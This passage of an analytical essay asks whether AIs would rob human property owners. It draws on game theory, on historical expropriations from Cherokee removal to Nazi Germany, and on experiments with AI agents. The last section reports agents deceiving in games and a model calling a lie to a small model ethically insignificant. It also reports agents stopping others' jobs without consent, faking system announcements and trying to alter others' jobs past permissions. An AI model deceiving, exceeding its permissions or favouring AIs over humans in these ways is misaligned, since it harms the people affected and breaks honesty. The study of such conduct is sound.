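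The AIs could jointly build an enforcer to hold them to the bargain, but whoever controlled it might be able to take everything. Each builder would therefore have a strong motive to hide a flaw in it, and the most skilled builder would be the most likely to succeed. Assadi adds that less sophisticated parties might be unable to design such an enforcer or inspect it properly. AIs of nearly equal skill might trust an enforcer they had built together, but weaker AIs would have to rely on it without being able to check it properly. The weaker AIs would then still need a general rule of property, even if the strongest no longer did.

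### Language models that read each other's strategies

Until recently, people wrote nearly all the programs in this kind of research. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could read such programs and write their own. They first showed models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time with the programs' names removed, and 84 per cent of the time when every other name in the code was scrambled too. Newer models can probably do better. An AI deciding whether to join a robbery would want to judge its partners more accurately than this, since it could lose everything by misjudging one of them.

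Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. They ran each pairing ten times, for ten rounds each. Before each new round, both agents could read the other's program from the previous round. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their own score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they made much use of programs written to mislead, yet they did not score much higher than their opponents.

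The researchers used the scores to calculate which kinds of agent would spread if successful ones multiplied. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and of deceptive agents were both stable. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can harm each other by taking the wrong colour, the purely self-interested agents displaced the other two kinds. Being able to read each other's code therefore did not generally give honest agents the advantage. The agents also saw only each other's short programs, not the neural networks that wrote them and could write different ones in the next round.

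Glass went further and let agents read strategies in plain language. In his game, one player has 60 units and either splits them equally or keeps them all, after reading how the other player would behave in the same position. Claude Opus 4.6 decided what each of nine strategies would do when paired with every strategy, including itself. Two other models agreed with 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions. Always keeping the units scored worst, and always splitting them scored second worst. The best-scoring strategies split the units with some players and kept them all with others.

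Glass then simulated what happens when high-scoring strategies become much more common, starting from 2,000 random mixtures of strategies. In about 80 per cent of runs, players who always shared almost died out, because one strategy punished them for being generous to exploiters. In the other 20 per cent, they ended up as about 17 per cent of players. In those populations, a strategy that Glass calls chivalry treated each player as that player would treat someone who always shares.

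Glass assumes that each extra unit is worth less to a player who already has many, so taking everything from one harmless player adds only 0.68 to the taker's score, while losing a protector's share lowers it by 3.43. Exploiting harmless players therefore raises the taker's score only if there are more than five of them for each protector. A minority of AIs that insisted on protecting humans might deter the other AIs, provided that the others needed what the minority had to share.

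In Glass's game, players who always share also get their own turn with the 60 units, so everyone earns something from meeting them. Humans with nothing to offer would never get such a turn. None of the nine strategies represents someone who can only receive, so the game does not show whether chivalry could survive if it protected only such people.

### The ice-cream seller and Amazon

AIs might still respect human property even if they had ways of trusting one another that humans lacked, as Amazon respects the ice-cream seller's cart. Assadi stresses that Amazon and the seller share a legal system. He thinks that when a more sophisticated group gained by robbing a less sophisticated one, it often involved armies from societies that did not share a legal system.

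The example shows that a simple rule can protect people who do not understand the complicated arrangements around them. The seller only needs to know that the cart is his, and Amazon's lawyers recognise the same rule. If AIs used inspection and enforcers for their hardest bargains but kept ordinary property titles for everything else, human owners could keep using them too.

But Amazon relies on the same courts that protect the seller. It has no private way to secure its warehouses that would still work if those courts stopped protecting small traders. AIs that could verify one another's promises might have such a way, and could then withdraw legal protection from humans without putting their own factories at risk. The example therefore supports Assadi only if AIs continue to depend on the general rule, and mutual inspection puts that in doubt.

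### A leap like language

Filan thought the example was a good argument that very few differences in sophistication amount to a leap in coordination, as language was, but a bad argument that no leaps remain. He expected more partly because humans were the first species on Earth to build a technological civilisation, so they are probably not much cleverer than a species must be to do so.

Assadi wondered whether humans had become cleverer than they needed to be, perhaps to aim projectiles, before some other change made civilisation possible. Something other than a lack of intelligence may have held other species back too. Octopuses, for example, are clever but live alone, so they cannot build much. Still, he agreed that humans were very unlikely to be the cleverest creatures possible.

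One of his four answers to the idea of another leap was that it might never happen, since what looks like a new kind of coordination could just be better communication. This is hard to assess without a clear example of a leap that humans could not make, though Filan thought he deserved some leniency because he was trying to describe something humans might be unable to understand.

Assadi also argued that a leap does less harm when both sides already share a system of property. A shared system would make robbery more disruptive, but AIs that had found a better system might accept the disruption of leaving the old one.

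His third answer was that some AIs would make the leap and others would not, and those left behind would see the robbery of humans as a warning. This point is stronger here than it was against a rule that protects all AIs, because an AI that could not inspect its superiors would be in the same group as a human shareholder. But the strongest AIs would care about the weaker ones' fears only if the weaker ones were useful or dangerous enough.

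Assadi's last answer was that humans might make the leap as well, by improving themselves.

### Whether humans could take part

Running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer might let others simulate the person before agreeing to a deal. Filan accepted that this might work, but expected AIs to remain much cheaper to simulate and upgrade, because engineers cannot redesign a human brain from scratch even after copying it. Assadi answered that the higher cost might be a reason not to employ humans, but not enough reason to shut them out of the property system when so much capital was at stake. That holds if the AIs would lose the capital by excluding the humans who own it, but if they could take it, the amount at stake would be a reason to exclude those humans.

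Yudkowsky and Soares do not think humans could realistically be enhanced enough to compete with superintelligences. They suggest that society could instead hold back AI development, work on enhancing humans, and leave the problem to the smarter people this produces. That would avoid the scenario discussed here, but it would not protect humans if the scenario occurred.

Humans could also send AI representatives. Tennenholtz had such representatives in mind from the start, and gives the example of the simple programs that bid for eBay's users. A representative would have to be loyal to its owner, able to make promises that other AIs could verify, and skilled enough to spot a dishonest proposal. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that humans could tell a trustworthy design for a new mind from one that would cheat them, and people would face the same difficulty in choosing a representative. They might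 understand an older, weaker AI well enough to trust it, but a stronger one could fool it.

Part of this problem may be easier to solve. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner note that people can read and test the program an agent submits, even though they cannot read the network that wrote it. Glass's strategies are in plain language, so people could write them too. A landowner could therefore check a written instruction never to sell her home, though this would help only if her representative could not get around it.

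Even a perfect representative would not give other AIs a reason to make a deal with its owner. In the game with the old man, a program acting for him could read both traders' programs and detect that the traders were about to rob him, but it would have nothing to withhold from them. It could help him only if it could do something that affected the traders.

The owner of shares in the chip factory might have one such option. She could set up a program, readable by everyone, that wrecks the machines if anyone takes her shares. In the earlier example, an AI that pays her collects 60 a year. With the program in place, an AI that robs her collects 100 if it can disable the program first, and otherwise gets nothing. Robbing her then yields more on average than paying her only if the chance of disabling the program is above 60 per cent. An AI that designed the factory and runs it every day might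 well have a better chance than that.

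## Colonised peoples and other groups robbed while property stayed safe for the rest

If the precedent argument is right, people who rob one group should find their own property less secure afterwards. Governments have often taken property from one group while still protecting everyone else's, so history offers some evidence on whether the other owners lost confidence.

Robbing one group can damage an economy in two ways. It can drive out or kill people who did useful work, and it can frighten other owners into investing less. AIs that robbed human rentiers would lose no workers, so only the second kind of damage could deter them. The two should be distinguishable, because losing skilled people mostly hurts the firms and trades they worked in, whereas fear should also affect owners with no connection to the victims.

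### Buying Indian land while the tribes were strong

The largest case is the United States. *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples in North America* (Farrell, Burow and colleagues, 2021) compares the historical territories of tribes in the contiguous states with what they hold today. The tribes have lost 93.9 per cent of their land, or 98.9 per cent if land that several tribes shared is counted once for each of them. About 42 per cent of the tribes have no recognised land, and the others hold on average 2.6 per cent of their former area. These percentages are approximate because the researchers had to map the old territories by whole counties.

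The law professor Stuart Banner argues in *How the Indians Lost Their Land* (2005) that settlers acquired most of the land through purchases and treaties, which became more coercive over time. Oberly (2006) summarises Banner's three legal stages in a review of the book. Until 1763, English law treated Indians as full owners who could sell to anyone. After that, only a tribe could sell, and only to the Crown or later the United States. From 1823, American courts recognised only their right to occupy the land.

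In another review, the historian Foner (2006) objects that Banner plays down conquest. Foner regards land treaties made after a military defeat as conquest in legal form. For example, after American troops defeated an Indian force at Fallen Timbers in 1794, a treaty transferred most of Ohio and Indiana to the federal government for a fee.

There is less dispute about why the young United States paid at all. Carlos, Feir and Redish (2022), in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy*, describe a government with little money and no standing army, facing nations that could fight well or side with a European rival. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson wrote that an Indian war would cost taxpayers a thousand times what the intruding settlers' land was worth, and he thought it cheaper to send troops against the settlers.

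That calculation changed as the white population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870. Carlos and colleagues found that even sparse settlement in a neighbouring county made a tribe more likely to cede its land. In *The elasticity of force*, Wood (1992) concludes that the government used its military strength to push down the prices it paid. Slate's *The True Cost of the Louisiana Purchase* (2017) puts the total paid for 222 cessions in the Louisiana Territory at about 2.6 billion dollars, including later legal settlements, still far less than the land was worth.

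Tribes were therefore safest when they could make their property hard to seize. Their property became less secure as they lost that power, even though settlers cared as much as ever about their own titles.

### Stronger titles for settlers

Carlos and colleagues argue that settlers' property rights grew stronger while Indian rights weakened. The Supreme Court's decision in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810) contributed to both. In the 1790s Georgia's legislature sold a huge tract of land in a corrupt deal, and the next legislature cancelled the sale. The Court ruled that Georgia could not take the land back from people who had since bought it in good faith, and the ruling became a landmark in the protection of contracts. But Indians had never ceded the land, and the Court also held that their title did not prevent Georgia from selling a future right to it. Oberly notes that this part of the decision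 is hardly known to constitutional scholars, who know the part about contracts well.

In 1830, the same Congress that passed the Indian Removal Act also passed the Preemption Act, which protected squatters from speculators by letting them buy the land they had settled (Jenkins and Gray 2023). In 1840, two years after the army marched the Cherokees west, Alexis de Tocqueville wrote that in no other country was the love of property "keener or more alert" than in the United States.

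Investors do not seem to have been frightened either. In a conversation with fellow historian Lee, Claudio Saunt describes how bankers in the north-eastern states and abroad helped finance the removal of 80,000 people, using joint-stock companies and bonds. They were speculating in the land the tribes were losing, which would have been foolish if they thought the losses made American titles unsafe. Some investors lost money in 1842, when Mississippi refused to repay bonds it had issued for a bank, but the financial crash that had already ruined the bank explains the default better than the example of removal does.

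### Jefferson, Jackson and the Cherokees

Assadi accepts that the United States took nearly everything from the Indians, but denies that doing so served the country's interest. In Assadi's account, Jefferson wanted Indians to adopt modern farming so they would need much less land and could part with the rest. Andrew Jackson abandoned the policy in the 1830s, partly out of racism and partly because the government could not keep white settlers off Cherokee land. Other tribes then had no reason to trust American promises, which made the Indian wars worse.

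Parts of this are true. The Cherokees had a constitutional government and a newspaper in two languages, and *Evidence of Surplus Production in the Cherokee Nation Prior to Removal* (Wishart, 1995) shows that most of their households grew more food than they needed. The US government was also weak against its own citizens. In 1852 a Californian senator defended the rejection of 18 treaties by saying that the whole army could not keep miners off the land those treaties reserved for Indians.

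But Jefferson's policy was closer to Jackson's than Assadi suggests. Foner observes that Indians had been farming for centuries before Jefferson proposed to teach them. In 1802 Jefferson's government promised Georgia that it would end Indian title within the state. The next year Jefferson wrote privately that he would be glad to see influential Indians run into debt, because they would then sell land to pay it off. A history excerpted by the online library Perlego says removal continued two centuries of policy, since officials again went to great trouble to get treaties signed. But only a minority faction of the Cherokees signed the treaty at New Echota in 1835, and American troops enforced it even though the Cherokee government had rejected it.

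The Cherokees farmed like their neighbours, but this did not save them, and it may have made their land more attractive. The gold that prospectors found there in 1828 also made the land more attractive, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

Defending Jefferson on AXRP, Assadi imagined tribes needing perhaps a tenth of their land and giving up the rest in a "semi-coerced sale". He called this plan economically rational, though not just. If he is right, AIs could rationally make humans sell most of what they own on terms humans would never freely accept.

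### Whether removal paid

Removal cost about 75 million dollars, against an original budget of 500,000, and took more than 40 per cent of federal spending in 1836, according to a review of Saunt's book *Unworthy Republic* (2020). The war to expel the Seminoles from Florida lasted seven years and killed about 1,500 American soldiers. In *The price of Cherokee removal*, Gregg and Wishart (2012) estimate that American taxpayers bore about 44 per cent of the total social cost of removing the Cherokees. The Cherokees' largest loss was land for which they received no payment.

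The government then sold the land it had cleared. A writer for the Josephy Library, working from memory of Saunt's book, says that income from the sales slightly exceeded the cost of removal. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that the Treasury may have come close to breaking even. The Treasury's accounts would also leave out the gains to planters who acquired cotton land and to states that gained settlers. Jackson told Congress that removal would let Mississippi and Alabama advance "in population, wealth, and power", according to Teach US History's *Andrew Jackson and Indian Removal*.

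Removal could benefit the people who demanded it even if it was a bad bargain for the country. Pressure for it came mainly from the South, but taxpayers everywhere paid for it. The House of Representatives passed the act by only a few votes. A group of AIs might likewise push to seize human property because they would get most of it and other AIs would pay much of the cost.

As for the damage to trust, fighting did become more common. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade* summarises work by the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney, who found many treaties and few battles until about 1830, and then a shift towards war. But Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that Anderson and McChesney link the shift to the standing army that came out of the Mexican War of the 1840s. Until then settlers mostly had to do their own fighting, perhaps with help from a local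 militia, and they had less reason to bargain once they could leave it to soldiers whom other people paid for.

Tribes also kept signing treaties. Carlos and colleagues traced the first transfer of land in each of 1,855 present-day counties between 1790 and 1871, and about a third of these transfers came after the 1830s. The wording of the agreements grew harsher over the century, which suggests that the tribes signed because they had become weaker, not because they still trusted the federal government.

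Assadi may be right that broken promises made some of the later wars worse. But the people who lost trust were other Indians, who had every reason to think they were next. White landowners had no such reason, so the distrust could restrain the government only as far as Indians could retaliate. In an AI economy, robbing some humans would similarly frighten other humans, but the precedent argument works only if it frightens AIs.

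### Indian owners inside the American legal system

Assadi puts much weight on humans and AIs sharing a legal system before humans become obsolete. Some Indians joined the settlers' system of property and kept their land. In the 1830s, officials in Michigan urged the local Indian communities to move west, but only 651 of roughly 8,000 people went. By 1850 about 6,000 were living on reservations or on land they had bought at ordinary public sales with money saved from treaty payments. Carlos and colleagues think they probably succeeded because settlers wanted land in Michigan less than they wanted land in Georgia.

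Allotment had a much worse result. The Dawes Act of 1887 allowed the government to break up reservations into individual plots and sell what was left over. Tribes held about 138 million acres in 1887 and only 48 million by 1934. Farrell and colleagues describe this loss of 90 million acres as an often-cited figure. Much of the lost land was "surplus", but people also lost individually owned plots. The government at first held each plot in trust. Once officials declared the owner competent, she received full title, so she could sell the land and had to pay tax on it. Many owners then lost their plots to buyers, creditors or tax collectors.

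In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could break a treaty with a tribe without the tribe's consent. White landowners kept their constitutional right to compensation if the government took their farms.

Some tribes lived partly on financial assets, like rentiers in an AI economy. The Journal of the Civil War Era's *The Case of the Abstracted Indian Bonds* (2022) describes a fund of bonds worth 3 million dollars that the US government held for 17 tribes as payment for land. A man named Bailey plundered the fund in 1860, and a House investigation concluded that the tribes deserved compensation. But the tribes had no control over their own money, and officials had kept buying southern bonds for the fund even though an 1841 law required them to buy federal ones.

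The Osage of Oklahoma came closest to living entirely off what they owned. They kept the rights to the oil under their reservation when the government divided the surface in 1906, and by the 1920s each share in the royalties brought in a large income. Courts and officials placed many Osages under guardians, usually local white men, saying that the Osages could not manage money. David Grann's *Killers of the Flower Moon* (2017) cites a government study which found that guardians had stolen at least $8 million by 1925. Other people murdered Osages to inherit their shares.

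Oil companies nevertheless went on paying large sums for Osage leases. Everyone knew whose money the guardians were stealing, and a company's own title did not depend on whether an Osage widow could spend her royalties. Congress responded in 1925 by limiting who could inherit the shares. The tribe still owns the oil, but for years its title did little to protect its members.

### Tasmania

Assadi considers the colonisation of Tasmania the most plausible case of total expropriation that was clearly rational for the takers, but he gets several details wrong. On AXRP he called the Tasmanians "basically extinct", apart from one small population of mixed descent, and thought the survivors of the war had gone to Baffin Island, which is in the Canadian Arctic.

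British colonists arrived in Tasmania in 1803 and spread inland over Aboriginal hunting grounds. The worst of the fighting, known as the Black War, lasted from the mid-1820s to 1831. It killed more than 200 colonists and a larger but uncertain number of Aboriginal people. The government declared martial law in 1828, and in the early 1830s it moved about 200 survivors to Flinders Island, off the north-east coast. Disease and bad conditions killed most of them. In 1847 the authorities moved the remaining 47 to Oyster Cove, near Hobart.

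Other Aboriginal families survived outside the settlement, including those descended from women who lived with sealers on the Bass Strait islands. Their descendants are part of an Aboriginal community that has recovered some land since 1995. About 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander in the 2021 census.

Assadi also writes that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. But the government's agent, George Augustus Robinson, negotiated with leaders such as Tongerlongeter, whose people stopped fighting at the end of 1831. The historian Henry Reynolds argues in *Fate of a Free People* (1995) that they stopped in return for promises that the colonial government failed to keep.

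The colonists farmed land taken from Aboriginal people, and held it by grant from the same government that removed those people to Flinders Island. The removal ended the colonists' fear of Aboriginal raids, and there is little sign that it made them worry about their own grants.

### Princes and nobles who kept their wealth

Assadi is more convincing when he says that conquerors rarely take everything. The Spanish made nobles of some of the Aztec royal family, the Mexican city of Tlaxcala kept part of its land, and many Indian princes kept their thrones under British rule. The question is whether the conquerors let these people keep their property because they feared the effect of robbing them.

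Assadi told Filan that the Spanish had ennobled Aztec royals because it made the country easier to run, which is probably correct. There were few Spaniards in Mexico, and they relied on Nahua nobles to collect tribute and organise labour. Hernán Cortés granted one of Moctezuma's daughters the town of Tacuba and its tribute, but he hanged Cuauhtémoc, the last Aztec ruler, on suspicion of plotting. Tlaxcala had supplied thousands of soldiers for the conquest, and for generations its leaders cited this when they asked the Crown for privileges. They kept their own local government, though Spaniards still encroached on their land.

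The Mongols spared northern China's farmers for a similar reason. Assadi told Filan that some Mongols wanted to turn the country into pasture until Yelü Chucai, a Khitan official, persuaded them that they would gain more by taxing the inhabitants. Those taxes depended on the farmers staying alive and working, whereas the owner of shares in an automated factory has nothing comparable to offer.

British India gives more support to the precedent argument. From 1848 to 1856 the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, annexed a series of princely states, often on the ground that the ruler had died without a natural heir. The annexations alarmed other rulers, and some who lost by them, such as the Rani of Jhansi, became leaders of the rebellion of 1857. Many other princes, including the Nizam of Hyderabad, stayed loyal, and Dalhousie's successor compared their states to a breakwater in a storm. In 1858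 Queen Victoria promised to respect the princes' rights and to seek no more territory in India.

Here, taking from some owners did frighten others, and the government changed its policy as a result. But the frightened princes had soldiers, revenue and obedient subjects, and the British had just seen how useful loyal princes could be. The British stopped for that reason, not because they thought the annexations endangered property in London. Independent India ended Hyderabad's autonomy in 1948, when the Nizam was no longer useful to an empire, although he kept a large private fortune.

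### Slavery and its abolition

Enslaved Americans, who numbered nearly 4 million by 1860, lived under the same government as the people who robbed them. For generations, southern law denied them almost all property rights and let their owners take everything they produced, while white southerners bought land, signed contracts and borrowed money against the people they owned. Enslaved people were extremely useful, but this did not protect them, because their owners could command their work by force, just as the masters of Hume's weak creatures could.

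Slavery did make some free people less safe. Kidnappers sold free Black northerners into slavery, including the musician Solomon Northup in 1841. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, an official earned 10 dollars for sending an accused person south and 5 dollars for releasing them. Many white northerners came to fear the political power of slaveholders, which gives some support to Assadi's argument. But few of them had reason to fear being enslaved themselves, and the danger fell mostly on people who looked like the victims.

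Abolition provides a second test. Slaveholders had warned that an attack on slavery would threaten every kind of property. The United States abolished slavery in 1865, and the Fourteenth Amendment barred compensation to slaveholders in 1868. This was just, because nobody has a rightful claim to own another person, but it wiped out assets valued at roughly 3 billion dollars. The South became much poorer, though the destruction of the war and the freed people's choice to work shorter hours explain a good deal of that. Northern investors did not conclude that the government would take their factories next, and the national railway network roughly doubled in length between 1865 and 1873. Investors could see why the government had abolished this one kind of property, and why the reason did not apply to theirs.

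### Jewish owners in Nazi Germany

After 1933 the Nazi government and its supporters pressed Jewish owners to sell their businesses for much less than they were worth. From late 1938 the government made sales compulsory, and it later confiscated what the owners had left as it deported and murdered them.

Kilian Huber, Volker Lindenthal and Fabian Waldinger measured part of the economic cost in *Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance* (2021), which studied large German companies that lost their Jewish managers after the Nazis took power. These companies' share prices, dividends and returns on assets fell lastingly compared with those of other companies. The lost market value came to about 1.8 per cent of Germany's national product. Managers with a good education or close ties to other firms were especially hard to replace.

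This was the cost of losing productive people. The method could not detect a fear that all owners shared equally, because such a fear would lower every firm's share price and leave the gap between the two groups unchanged. Other evidence suggests that non-Jewish owners were not very afraid. Christoph Buchheim and Jonas Scherner argue in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy* (2006) that the regime generally let industrialists keep their firms and offered them contracts they could refuse. It also sold government holdings in banks and steel companies to private investors. Many businessmen were eager to buy Jewish firms cheaply.

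A few non-Jewish owners lost their property too. The government forced the aircraft manufacturer Hugo Junkers to hand over his patents and company, and seized the fortune of the steel magnate Fritz Thyssen after he broke with Hitler in 1939. These cases fit the lesson Assadi draws from Niemöller. But both men had opposed the regime, so other industrialists could conclude that obedience would keep them safe.

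After defeating Germany, the Allies made many of those who had bought Jewish firms return them or pay again. Humans in an AI economy could hope for something similar only if a stronger outside power took their side.

### Ugandan Asians

In August 1972 Idi Amin, the military ruler of Uganda, gave most of the country's Asians 90 days to leave. They had run much of Uganda's trade and industry. The government gave their shops, factories and farms to soldiers, officials and other supporters. According to commonly quoted figures, the value of manufacturing output fell by about two thirds between 1972 and 1979.

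Much of this damage came from the loss of the previous owners' skills and connections. Many of the new owners had never run a business. They could sell the stock on the shelves, but they did not know the suppliers or have credit to order more. An automated factory would not be damaged this way if its human shareholders disappeared.

The seizures also spread, as Assadi's argument predicts. Within months Amin took British-owned companies and tea estates, and soldiers robbed and killed African Ugandans with little fear of punishment. Any owner had good reason not to invest. It is hard to say how much the expulsion added to owners' fear, because Amin's army was already killing its opponents before 1972. The Nazi government was also murderous, but unlike Amin's, it gave most non-Jewish owners a fairly clear idea of whose property it would take.

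Later Ugandan governments invited the Asians to return and gave back many of their properties, because they wanted the owners' money and experience. Human rentiers could not offer AIs either of these.

### How far these cases apply to AIs

A list of famous robberies is a biased sample because it leaves out the times people spared a weak group for fear of the precedent, which give historians little to write about. These cases can therefore show that governments have robbed one group without making other owners feel unsafe, but not how often fear has prevented a robbery.

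Also, the robbers and victims in all these cases were human. Sympathy gave some victims allies, such as the many Americans who opposed removal, and hatred made other robberies worse than greed alone would have. AIs might have neither sympathy nor hatred. The line between AIs and humans might also be clearer than a line of race or religion, or much less clear if many beings were part human and part machine.

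Most of the victims had labour to take, could fight, or lived on land that the takers wanted. Someone who owned only shares and did no work would be easier to rob than the Seminoles, and her absence would do less harm than that of a Jewish manager or an Asian shopkeeper. But shares and bonds are worth something only while courts and companies honour them, so cancelling them might alarm other investors more than taking a hunting ground did. The Osage and the tribes with bonds are the closest examples, but there are too few to settle the question.

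Assadi could also reply that most colonised peoples began outside the property system of those who robbed them. That distinction is fair for Tasmania and much of North America, but it does not apply to German Jews, who had been equal citizens throughout the German Empire since 1871. For more than 60 years they had owned shares in the same companies as other Germans, recorded their titles in the same registers and sued in the same courts. That is longer than the few decades Assadi and Filan imagined for humans and AIs.

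## What experiments with today's AI agents show about the treatment of weaker parties

The robbers in the historical cases were all human, but researchers have more recently watched AI agents trade, share resources and enforce rules. In a few of these experiments, one agent has nothing to give back. The agents are language models that learn from human writing, and companies train them to be considerate and to serve human owners. If they treat a weak party fairly, they may do so because of this training rather than because traders gain from being fair.

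### An agent that cannot repay

A common test of generosity is the dictator game, in which one player receives money and decides how much to give another. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) explains that the recipient has no say, so the giver has no strategic reason to be generous. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models with human players and found that none gave as humans do.

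*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested a similar choice in two workplace simulations. It paired five models in every combination, with about 20 valid sessions for each pair. In the first simulation, one agent had just enough computing capacity to run its own six batches of software tests. The other had no capacity and nothing to give back, but a quarter of the first agent's capacity would have run all of the second agent's twelve small batches. The instructions were only to do what the situation called for.

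In the second simulation, each agent was told to buy everything on its shopping list. One agent had enough money for its own six items, and the other had none. The first agent could have paid for all eight items on the other's list by giving up one of its own.

| Agent that held the resources | Gave computing capacity | Gave money when it had a list to complete |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% | 26% |
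| GPT-5.5 | 95% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 88% | 19% |
| Kimi K3 | 98% | 4% |
| Average | 81% | 12% |

The simulations differ in other ways, so the shopping list may not explain the whole drop. But agents that kept the money often gave the list as their reason, and in one session GPT-5.5 repeated on every turn that a transfer would stop it from completing its purchases. AIs with lasting goals of their own would be more like the agents with lists, so their generosity would be a poor substitute for property norms.

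The low figure does not show that these agents would rob anyone, because the second agent owned nothing and an agent that keeps its own money does not violate property norms.

### Which parties the agents favour

Cassel and colleagues also ran the shopping simulation with false names. Claude Opus 4.8 gave money in 55 per cent of sessions when its partner's name appeared as Claude Opus 4.8, and in 21 per cent when it appeared as GPT-5.5. The partner's actual model made no detectable difference. In later sessions between two copies of Opus, the one with the money sometimes reasoned that copies of itself were not really competing.

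Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that giving models a score for how similar they were to a partner could make them cooperate, though the effect varied greatly between models. The data behind the score made little difference. If AIs decided whom to trust based on similarity, they could exclude humans.

Opus also showed less concern for smaller models. Cassel and colleagues asked it to set up possibly distressing experiments on 66 other models, and it tended to voice more concern for those with more parameters (adjustable internal numbers), with a rank correlation of 0.86. When it had to make a false promise to one of the smallest models, it reasoned that lying to something so small was not a meaningful ethical issue. An AI that applied the same standard to humans might care less about them once it was far larger than a human mind.

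The recipients in these experiments were all AIs. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents believe the other side is human. It assigned 64 agents, all based on the small model gpt-4o-mini, to groups and had each divide points between two others. Each agent chose one of 13 divisions, where 7 was balanced and lower numbers favoured its own group. When both groups were AIs and the two recipients came from different groups, agents chose 2.8 to 4.7 on average, depending on the payoffs. When agents were told that the other group was human, the average was 6.7 to 7.0, which is balanced or close to it.

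The favouritism returned in a weaker form (6.2 to 6.5) when a line in the agents' profiles said that everyone described as human was simulated. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have learned a norm of consideration for humans that they apply only when they believe a human is present. The agents gained nothing from their choices, so the experiment tests favouritism rather than greed.

Models can also put humans at a disadvantage without being told who is human. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) showed models two descriptions of the same product, one by a person and one by a model, and asked them to choose. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, recounted the data from the final version, published in PNAS in 2025, which covered 109 products, 100 paper abstracts and 250 films. All five models acting as buyers chose GPT-4's product descriptions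 77 to 95 per cent of the time, while human judges chose them 36 per cent of the time.

Żatuchin found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing. The models seem to favour machine prose in general, which would help any AI seller against a human who writes her own advertisements. The pattern may differ in hiring. Xu, Li and Jiang's *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) tested whether models favour résumés that resemble their own output. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), models preferred résumés they had written to those written by humans or other models. The measured bias against human résumés ranged from 68 to 88 per cent.

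These biases would hurt people who sell goods or look for work. The shareholder in the chip factory does neither, so the biases matter less to her than whether AIs would take her shares.

### Taking what others are using

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) came closer to testing this. In one of its four environments, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent running jobs on a shared computing budget too small for all the jobs. Any agent could stop or shrink another's job. GPT and Qwen agents did so without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode on average, Claude Sonnet 5 0.59 times, and Claude Opus 5 never.

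Episodes with such interference usually had a higher total score than episodes of the same scenario without it. The agents that took over jobs may therefore have been using the budget better, at the expense of particular users. The victims had the same powers as the other agents, so the experiment does not show how agents treat the weak. It does show that only some current models leave other agents' work alone when nothing stops them from interfering.

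The agents also coordinated badly. Teams of Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 64 per cent for a single Opus 5 agent that served everyone. At least for AIs like these, this fits Assadi's view that AIs would need property rules because they could not coordinate perfectly.

Cassel and colleagues ran another simulation on a real job scheduler, where one agent had filled the queue and the other could run nothing unless the first made room. The first agent gave up 22 per cent of its jobs on average. Every model cheated more often when it had nothing. Only Gemini agents without a place in the queue faked system announcements, sending ten that ordered the other agent to cancel its jobs. Agents made 153 attempts to alter each other's jobs directly, and the scheduler's permissions blocked every one. This technical barrier kept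 owners safe, but it would protect a human only as long as AIs could not get around it.

### Bargaining through a weaker agent

A human could keep legal title to her property and still become poorer through bad bargains. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market of invented customers and businesses to study how agents negotiate and how easily others can manipulate them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real people and their belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees each received $100 and a Claude agent that bought and sold for them without asking for approval. In the version whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

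In two parallel versions of the experiment, each person had an equal chance of getting Opus 4.5 or the smaller, weaker Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus on average got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, each about an eighth of the average price. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

People did not seem to notice the difference, and rated deals by both models almost equally fair. Of the 28 who had Haiku represent them in one mixed version and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. Some of them may have liked the goods better, but an owner would struggle to replace a weak representative if she couldn't tell that it was losing her money. The experiment supports the worry about losses through lawful deals more than the worry about robbery, because nobody could take anything without a deal.

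### Whether bystanders respond

The precedent argument depends on AIs reacting to how others treat third parties. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *CoopEval* by having six models play four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, with instructions to maximise their own points. The table gives the average payoff, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone cheats and 100 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulated selection process in which better-scoring models became more common.

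| Setting | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| One meeting | 7 | 2 |
| Repeated meetings with the same partner | 59 | 99 |
| New partners, whose past actions are visible | 32 | not tested |
| New partners, with their earlier partners' records visible too | 23 | not tested |
| A trusted mediator can play for those who ask | 70 | 100 |
| Contracts that players can enforce | 80 | 100 |

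The rows with new partners matter most for the precedent argument, because in those cases an agent must respond to what its partner did to someone else. Seeing the records of that partner's earlier partners should help the agent tell a cheat from an agent that punished a cheat, yet the models did worse when they had these records. They even cooperated less with agents that had just cooperated than with newcomers. Current models therefore seem poorly suited to the policing that would protect a human owner, though better models may learn to do it.

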